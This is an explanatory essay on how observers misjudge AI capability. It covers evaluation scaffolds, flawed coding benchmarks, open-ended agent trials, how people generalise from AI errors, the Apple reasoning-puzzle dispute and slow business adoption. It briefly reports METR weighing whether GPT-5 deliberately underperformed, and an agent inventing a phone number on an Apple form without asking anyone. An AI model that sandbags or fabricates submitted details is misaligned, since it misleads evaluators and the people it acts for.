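METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve much on a model whose maker has already trained it well for this kind of work. The 5% may be too low, since the team spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model. It is much easier to make a model perform worse by accident. METR also tried two popular open-source scaffolds with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own very simple one. An observer who picked one of them would have seen GPT-4 perform worse than it could, without knowing it.

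METR's 2026 note found that models did not have longer time horizons in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Many people had suspected they would, because the two companies have put a lot of work into these products. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if the scaffold made no difference. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%.

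Claude Code and Codex may still be better for programmers, who usually check in on the work and give new instructions. METR's tests had no user, but GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more. METR also acknowledges that its versions of both scaffolds were rough. The scoring software at first rejected some correct answers because of an extra space or line break. METR noticed only because it read the records of tasks on which the scaffolds had done surprisingly badly.

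Sometimes the surrounding software makes a very large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Fixing a poor setup can add nothing in one case and 37 points in another, so testers can't apply a general correction and have to look for problems each time. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the real test on a separate set, because tuning the setup on the test tasks would inflate the score. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

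A model may also underperform on purpose. METR considered this possibility for GPT-5 and judged it unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Tests that reject correct answers

A model can have enough tokens, the right tools and a good answer, and still fail because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the program's code, and has to write a fix. Tests that the model never sees, most of them from the programmers who originally solved the problem, decide whether the fix passes. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. An observer could easily have concluded that AI was reaching its limit at programming.

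OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes some failures on the benchmark to flaws in the test itself. OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The review found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for an excellent programmer.

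Most of the flawed tests accepted only one way to write the solution. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that used another name failed. Other tests covered work that the description left out. A programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematics library at the same time, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed because of the other two.

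The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. Someone who failed all of them and solved every other problem would score 84%, only three points above the best model. The highest achievable score could be lower than that, because OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 usually solved, or higher, because a lucky guess can pass a test that is too narrow. Models had also seen some of the solutions during training, which inflates scores. So by early 2026, a change of a few points on this benchmark was very weak evidence of how well AI could program.

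Flaws of this kind are hard to avoid. To remove unfair problems, OpenAI had already paid for a review in 2024 in which three experts checked each one. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which checked more coding problems, the tests in open-source projects are often too strict because programmers write them to confirm one particular change. They have no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

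The same tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because they couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. The benchmark therefore overstates how useful a model's first draft is, but because it gives no feedback, it may also hide what the model could do in a second draft.

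### Trials that look for the best achievable result

Some researchers have responded to these problems by running a few large trials instead of hundreds of small ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which a model works on a long, realistic task, people help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the record of what it did. In one well-known example, an Anthropic researcher had a team of Claude agents build a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000.

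Researchers need many tasks and many attempts to estimate how well a model usually does, but one success is enough to show that it can do something at all. Open-ended trials look for that success by giving the model enough money and help. Researchers might spend $20,000 on one task this way, but nobody can afford to do so for 500. In an automated test, a model fails if it meets a *CAPTCHA*, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. In an open-ended trial, someone solves the puzzle and the model carries on, so the result reflects the ability that researchers wanted to measure. Kapoor and colleagues also value these trials as an early warning, since something AI can do today only with a lot of money and help may soon be cheap and common.

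They tried the approach by asking an agent to create an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had to write the app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. This took about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went on sale.

People stepped in five times. Apple's rules required some of these interventions and a software crash caused another, but one was the agent's fault because it lost track of login details it already had. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on making and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

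A score of "passed" would have left out several notable details. When a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up without asking anyone. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. But during the long wait, the agent found a cheaper way to check for news on its own, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

The main objection is that one success reveals little about ordinary use. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

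$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If its maker publishes the success and doesn't mention the failures, readers will probably think the model is much more dependable than it is. Reporting the number of attempts only partly solves the problem, because one success in one attempt, as with the iPhone app, is consistent with a success rate of 90% or 30%.

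Kapoor and colleagues accept this objection and add others. Teams can't easily repeat each other's trials or use them to rank models. Judging the results takes experts a lot of time, and it can be hard to separate the model's work from that of the people who helped. Experts may also disagree about what a success means. Enthusiasts saw months of skilled engineering in the compiler, while critics compared it with professional compilers and found it poor.

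The objection is decisive when someone uses a trial to predict how a product will perform for a typical customer. It is much weaker when the claim is only that AI can do the task, because one genuine success establishes that. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget alongside the best result. They could have repeated the app-building stage for about $25 per run, but to measure how often the agent passes Apple's review, they would have had to submit many breathing-exercise apps.

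## Judging general ability from particular failures

ChatGPT has passed an MBA course in operations management, but it has also miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Both examples come from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024). A manager who saw only the counting mistake might well decide not to ask ChatGPT about operations. The same decision about a human applicant would be sound, because an adult who can't count three letters almost certainly can't pass an MBA course. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

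AI systems have much more uneven abilities than people do, a pattern that researchers call the *jagged frontier*. A system can fail at something a child finds easy and succeed at something that takes a specialist. A manager who sees ChatGPT miscount the letters in a word can therefore wrongly conclude that it would fail at another task. This mistake differs from that of a tester who stops a test too early, because the failure the manager saw was real.

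### One easy failure, two assumptions

Suppose an observer believes that an AI system has one ability for easy tasks and another for hard tasks, and that each is equally likely to be high or low. A system with high ability at easy tasks gets them right 98% of the time, and one with low ability gets them right 70% of the time. For hard tasks, the figures are 90% and 10%. Before seeing any evidence, the observer therefore gives the system a 50% chance of getting a hard task right. Let $r$ be the correlation the observer assumes between the two abilities. If $r$ is 1, the abilities are always both high or both low, and if $r$ is 0, they are independent.

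The system now fails one easy task. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its ability at easy tasks is low rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.02} \approx 94\%$$

The chance that its ability at hard tasks is high falls from $0.5$ to $0.5 - 0.4375r$, so the observer's estimate for a hard task becomes

$$0.9\,(0.5 - 0.4375r) + 0.1\,(0.5 + 0.4375r) = 0.5 - 0.35r$$

| Assumed correlation | Estimated chance of success on a hard task |
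|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 46.5% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 18.5% |

If the system is very good at hard tasks, its real chance of succeeding at one is 90%. After seeing a failure, an observer who assumes that AI abilities are weakly correlated, at 0.1, hardly changes the original estimate, while one who assumes a correlation of 0.9 now thinks the system will probably fail. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, so the second observer needs a better understanding of how AI abilities are correlated, which thinking harder about the failure won't provide.

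In this example, a failure on an easy task is 15 times as likely from a weak system as from a strong one, but a success is only 1.4 times as likely from a strong system as from a weak one, so it takes about eight successes to offset one failure. Trying the hard task would correct the error much faster, since a single success there raises the second observer's estimate from 18.5% to 51%, but someone who expects the system to fail four times out of five has little reason to try.

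It is reasonable to assume a strong correlation, because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. This is why Epoch AI can summarise benchmark results with a single index. A task's difficulty for people also gives some indication of its difficulty for models. METR's software results show that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The right value of $r$ depends on the pair of tasks. It is probably close to zero for letter counting and business management, but may be high for two programming tasks.

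### What people infer from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such revisions, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

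For most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. Its answer to a question about a television comedy, for example, didn't change what they expected of its arithmetic. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their beliefs, and applied it to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a revision more likely. This is consistent with the reasoning of the observers in the example above, though the percentages are a model's predictions and don't measure how much people changed their beliefs.

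When Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight real models, the most worrying errors were overestimates of ability. For users who would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 matched expectations worst, because people who had seen it answer well trusted it on questions it got wrong. The scores differed little, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best-matched model. The experiment supports the claim that people generalise too freely from single answers, but not that this mostly makes them underestimate AI.

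Dreyfuss and Raux tested more directly whether people assume that tasks difficult for humans are also difficult for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% correctly on average. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. It failed about one in five of the easiest problems and the same share of the hardest.

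The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it around a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and around 65% for the hardest. They overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it by about 15 percentage points on the hard ones. They had seen examples of its writing but none of its mathematics, so these errors came from their assumptions, not from watching it fail.

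In the next stage, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved another problem, and estimated again. A failure lowered their estimates more if the failed problem was easy for people, but the effect was modest. In the researchers' regression, failing a typical easy problem lowered estimates about five percentage points more than failing a typical hard one. Difficulty mattered more after a success, when solving a hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than solving an easy one. In this experiment, successes on hard problems therefore distorted beliefs at least as much as failures on easy ones.

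In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, people reacted more strongly to silly mistakes than to humanlike ones. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real cases in which Dewey had misunderstood a question. One group saw mistakes that a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones, which other parents had rated as equally useless. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, a humanlike mistake might be advice on where to install it, and a stranger one might be advice on baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about six people in the first of these groups and 15 in the second went on to use Dewey, so the effect on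 actual use is less certain. Both groups saw only errors, although most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so this selection can't explain the difference between them.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants continued to expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated after seeing results that showed otherwise. They also overestimated AI compared with themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what a newer model, GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose. This experiment concerned choices rather than ability, but it is further evidence that people base their expectations of AI on themselves.

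### Losing confidence after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined what people do after they see a machine make mistakes at the task they need done. In most of its five experiments, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. A statistical model predicted the same students' performance. Some participants first saw the model's results, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or a human's.

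The model did better than people in every experiment. On a second task, ranking American states by air traffic, it made about half as much error as they did. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Most participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better than people, and in three of the four relevant experiments, even those who saw it do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Watching the model lowered confidence in it every time, but watching people make larger mistakes lowered confidence in people in only one experiment.

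Some of this behaviour has little to do with beliefs about ability. Participants who had equal confidence in the model and the human mostly bet on the human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which suggests they also care about control. Refusing to use AI is therefore weak evidence that someone underestimates it.

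Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people tended to trust algorithms they had not yet seen err. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, and 30% when it was labelled as other people's. In another, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, and 66% preferred it to their own. Many writers have cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues point out that its results fit theirs, because participants in that paper who hadn't seen the model perform had either preferred it or been indifferent.

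In one study, 70 national security professionals, most of them American government employees or contractors, made forecasts about world events and business. They gave algorithmic advice much less weight than 301 members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They also heavily discounted human advice, so the result may reflect experts' confidence in themselves more than their opinion of machines.

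Later reviews find no strong general dislike of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion, around a fifth of a standard deviation. It varied with the setting and was changing quickly. A separate analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for a personal touch.

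Two recent projects test the question with generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more.

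The participants did not overreact to errors. If they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and didn't mind risk, they should have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids were too low after one error but fell much more slowly than the tool's success rate. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, since they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at doing so.

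Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, found that blatant mistakes put people off algorithms more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. A blatant mistake is one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. The four experiments included one with a language model on a reasoning task. Participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake in much the same way, so people may be applying an ordinary rule about competence rather than showing a special prejudice against machines.

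The two results are compatible if the visibility of errors matters more than the difficulty of the task. In the diagram experiment, the researchers expected errors on simple and complex diagrams to be about equally noticeable, but in everyday use, errors on easy tasks are easier to notice. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word, but few people can judge a proof or a contract analysis. Users will therefore recognise many failures on easy tasks and few successes on hard ones, even if the system does well at both.

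### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have separated *competence*, the underlying knowledge or ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in a 2020 paper, arguing that a fair comparison between humans and machines gives both similar constraints. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for the human eye to detect, so people and classifiers may differ here partly in what they can perceive and not in how well they understand the picture.

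The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which people judge language models unfairly by human standards. The first is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it. For example, a model may answer poorly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, yet consistently assign a higher probability to the grammatical version of a sentence than to the ungrammatical one. The second is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't use.

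Letter counting is a good example of an incidental obstacle. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that before a language model receives text, software cuts it into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. One common system splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The three resulting numbers don't directly show how many times "p" appears, so a model's failure to count the letter is very weak evidence about its knowledge of business or law.

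The distinction can also become an excuse, because anyone can call an embarrassing failure a performance error. Showing that a model has the competence requires removing the supposed obstacle and checking whether the model then succeeds. Research on *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others believe, includes such a test. In a classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the person believes is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, often failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, Pi and colleagues later spelled out what a transparent bag allows someone to see, and many of the errors disappeared. Those errors seem to have come from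 a poor understanding of transparent bags rather than of beliefs. However, the added explanation also makes the question easier, and a person wouldn't need it.

Unfair comparisons often involve an idealised person who is never careless, tired or badly instructed. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen found an example in research on sentences with several nested clauses. Earlier researchers had concluded that language models handled these sentences worse than people, but they had given the people instructions and practice and the models neither. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people. The adults in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment also fell short of the ideal, getting a third of the school mathematics problems wrong.

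### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so the researchers could make the puzzle longer by adding discs, without changing its rules.

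On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning instead of more, although they had tokens left. They still failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when given the solution method. The researchers concluded that these models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain level of complexity. Many commentators went further, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, asked in a headline whether the paper was a knockout blow.

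The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus, partly as a joke, and later acknowledged mistakes in it, but two of its points were important. A full list of moves for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles wouldn't fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. The river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of characters have to cross in a small boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, but Apple's team had scored models as failing those versions. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, and they wrote one.

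The token limit explains only some of the failures. The table uses an assumed length of about ten tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance that a model would write a perfect list if it had a 99.7% chance of getting each move right, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
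| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

Answers exceed the limit only at 13 or more discs, but the models were already failing at eight to ten. However, the last column shows that a model can go from near-certain success to near-certain failure without getting any worse at choosing a move, because small slips add up over a long list. That would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, if the models already had it and made mistakes in carrying it out. It doesn't explain why they reasoned less on harder puzzles. Lawsen and others noted that models sometimes wrote that the full list was too long and described the pattern instead, which may partly explain the reduced reasoning.

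A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated two of the puzzles that summer. On river crossings that have a solution, the model they tested could handle more than 100 pairs, so most of the apparent failure on that puzzle disappeared. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when the team let them work in stages, so this part of Apple's result held up. In mid-2025, reasoning models couldn't reliably write out a few hundred exact moves, although a simple computer program can. Lawsen's request for a program doesn't fully rebut this finding, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet and a model may have remembered one.

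The broader conclusion held up less well. In July 2025, a month after the paper came out, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that were new that year. A proof of a few pages makes different demands from a list of a thousand moves, so the result doesn't refute Apple's measurements, but it counts against reading them as a limit on mathematical reasoning. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant had GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without special reasoning training, solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which took 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They prompted the model for one move at a time and had several copies of it vote on each.

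Meyerson's team told the model which rule to follow, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have discovered the method. But the models Apple tested had failed even when they were given the method. A better scaffold fixed a failure that many readers had taken as proof that AI can't reason. Apple's team also didn't test people. Someone who had to write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake would probably fail too, and few observers would conclude that the person couldn't think.

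### When an easy failure is a real warning

Sceptics have a better argument than the silly mistakes themselves, which is that such a mistake can reveal *how* a system gets its correct answers. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam looks excellent until the examiner changes a number. If a model passes a hard test by recognising familiar material, its success won't carry over to new cases, and failure on an easy variation may be the only visible sign of this. Ullman's transparent bag was such a variation. In another example, from Vafa and colleagues, Llama 2, a 2023 model, worked out a footballer's final position after several players had swapped places, but failed a separate puzzle with very similar wording.

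The argument is strong when the easy task is part of the hard one. A system that loses track of who has swapped places with whom shouldn't schedule hospital shifts, however well it writes about medicine. The argument is also strong when the failure persists after testers reword the question, add tools and allow more time, or when all the evidence of success comes from tests that may have been in the training data. In these cases, it is reasonable to assume a high correlation, as the observer who chose 0.9 in the worked example did.

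An AI system's failure at one task is weak evidence that it can't do a harder one if the failure has a known cause that the harder task doesn't share, as with letter counting. It is also weak evidence if people have already checked the system on new examples of the harder task. If a system has found 30 real faults in programs it had never seen, an observer learns little about its ability to find faults from its inability to solve a riddle, because the direct evidence is much stronger. Someone who still suspects that the system is using a shallow method can change the harder task slightly and run it again.

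Even where the sceptics are right, they usually show that a system is less dependable than its best results suggest. That is a good reason not to rely on it unsupervised, but a genuine success is still evidence of what the system can do.

### The AI effect

People also stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this pattern in the 1970s, and it later became known as the *AI effect*. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, he said he realised that chess didn't require thought.

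Hofstadter knew exactly what Deep Blue had done, so he didn't underestimate it. He revised his opinion of chess instead, probably correctly, since Deep Blue couldn't do much else. The AI effect changes what people think a success means, and someone can know everything AI can do and still deny that any of it is intelligent. Survey answers about whether AI "really understands" medicine therefore reveal little about whether respondents know how well it diagnoses patients.

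The AI effect leads to a mistake about capability only when someone uses a view about intelligence to predict what a system can't do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, discusses the slogan that these models are "just autocomplete". The slogan is partly true, because developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, but it leaves out the further training and the scaffold around the finished model. Lin argues that people who take it as a full description dismiss what the whole system can do. For example, one lawyer may call a model autocomplete and still know that it can find the missing clause in a contract, while another assumes from the same word that it can't and never uploads the contract.

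## Slow adoption mistaken for low capability

New AI abilities don't quickly have visible economic effects, so people who judge AI by those effects can underestimate it. A finance minister who has never tested an AI system and knows nothing about AI might reason that if it could do an accountant's work, accounting firms would be cutting staff by now, and conclude that it can't because they aren't cutting staff.

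Suppose the minister starts with even odds that AI can do the work. If it can't, there will be no effect to see. If it can, let $v$ be the chance that the effect would be visible by now. After seeing none, the minister should put the probability that AI can do the work at

$$\frac{1-v}{2-v}$$

The probability falls from 50% to only 47% if $v$ is 10%, but to 9% if $v$ is 90%. The size of the drop therefore depends on how long a useful technology takes to show up in the economy, and earlier technologies give some idea of that.

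### Seed corn, electric motors and computers

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, gives the standard account of how new things spread. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as only the holdouts remain. Rogers defined five groups of adopters by cutting a bell curve at fixed points: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%), and laggards (the last 16%). An innovation spreads faster if it is clearly better than what it replaces, fits existing habits, is simple and easy to try, and has results other people can see.

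One of Rogers's main examples was a study of hybrid seed corn by Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross. The seed gave a noticeably better harvest, but it took from 1928 to 1941 for all but two of 259 Iowa farmers to adopt it. Most had heard of the seed years before they planted any, but they waited for neighbours' results and then tried it on a small part of their land.

Factories took decades to change over to electric motors. The economic historian Paul David made this the best-known case of slow adoption in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". As History News Network retells it, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 a thoughtful observer would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for driving machinery then, according to Devine (1983).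 Electric motors reached 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

The effect on productivity came late and suddenly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, then by over 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

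Factories were slow to switch from steam to electric power partly because owners had no reason to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from long rotating shafts and belts, and many owners added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The large productivity gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914. David and Wright attribute part of the productivity surge to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which raised wages and changed how firms hired and kept workers.

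A factory owner who kept the steam engine in 1900 was probably making a sound decision about whether switching to electric motors would pay. Thousands of such decisions were little evidence of what the motors could do, and an onlooker who concluded from them that an electric motor couldn't drive a lathe would have been wrong.

Computers led to a similar puzzle. In 1987, roughly two decades into the era of information technology, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

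Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that part of the problem lies in the statistics. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - s_N\,g_N$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls by about 10% while labour stays the same, so productivity seems to have dropped. But the ten have developed a better way of working, a valuable asset that the official figures don't count as output. When it raises output a few years later, the statistics have no record of the investment that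 produced it, so they overstate productivity growth. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

To estimate these hidden investments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare firms' stock market value with their recorded assets. In the published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they calculate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after allowing for investments related to computers and software. The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly. It also doesn't explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004, which was slightly larger after the correction in the 2018 draft. Early statistics are weak evidence either way, because a technology that never pays off would also lead firms to spend money at first and have less to show for it.

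These delays range from 13 years to about 45, but they can't be applied directly to AI, because a firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without putting up a building. But the minister has to count from when AI gained the particular ability, not from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. If AI first became able to do some accounting job in the spring of 2026, firms have had a few months to act on it, and $v$ is close to zero.

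### How much businesses use AI

In September 2023, when the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes. By late 2025 the share was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. With that wording, 17.3% of businesses reported using AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI more. Among those with at least 250 employees, the six-survey average was 40.7% in October, according to a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026).

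Other sources give much higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. Those businesses come from the transaction records of Ramp, a payments firm, and may not be typical. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites the Ramp figure alongside a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Over a third of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. So an observer can find support for saying that a quarter of businesses use AI, or half, or nearly all.

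None of these counts measures how much work AI does. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In July, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. A fifth said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. But AI usually helped with only part of a task. Even in software design, where use was highest, only 10% of the workers who do that task said AI did most or all of it.

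Large effects on the economy would be surprising when use is this shallow, however capable AI is. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI up and 37% reported a positive effect on earnings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains*. When the Census Bureau asked businesses last winter how AI had changed their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

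*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives saw no effect from it on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. Still, on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so many of the people who decide how a firm uses it have little experience of what it can do.

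### From writing code to releasing software

In software, a large gain from AI can shrink before anyone outside notices it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who began to use an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer people in the comparison group would already be using AI privately. The table gives output after adopting the tools as a multiple of output without them. A *commit* is a saved batch of changes, and a *pull request* is a proposal to add changes to a project.

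| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps had grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. An observer who judged AI by the software people use would have seen no effect.

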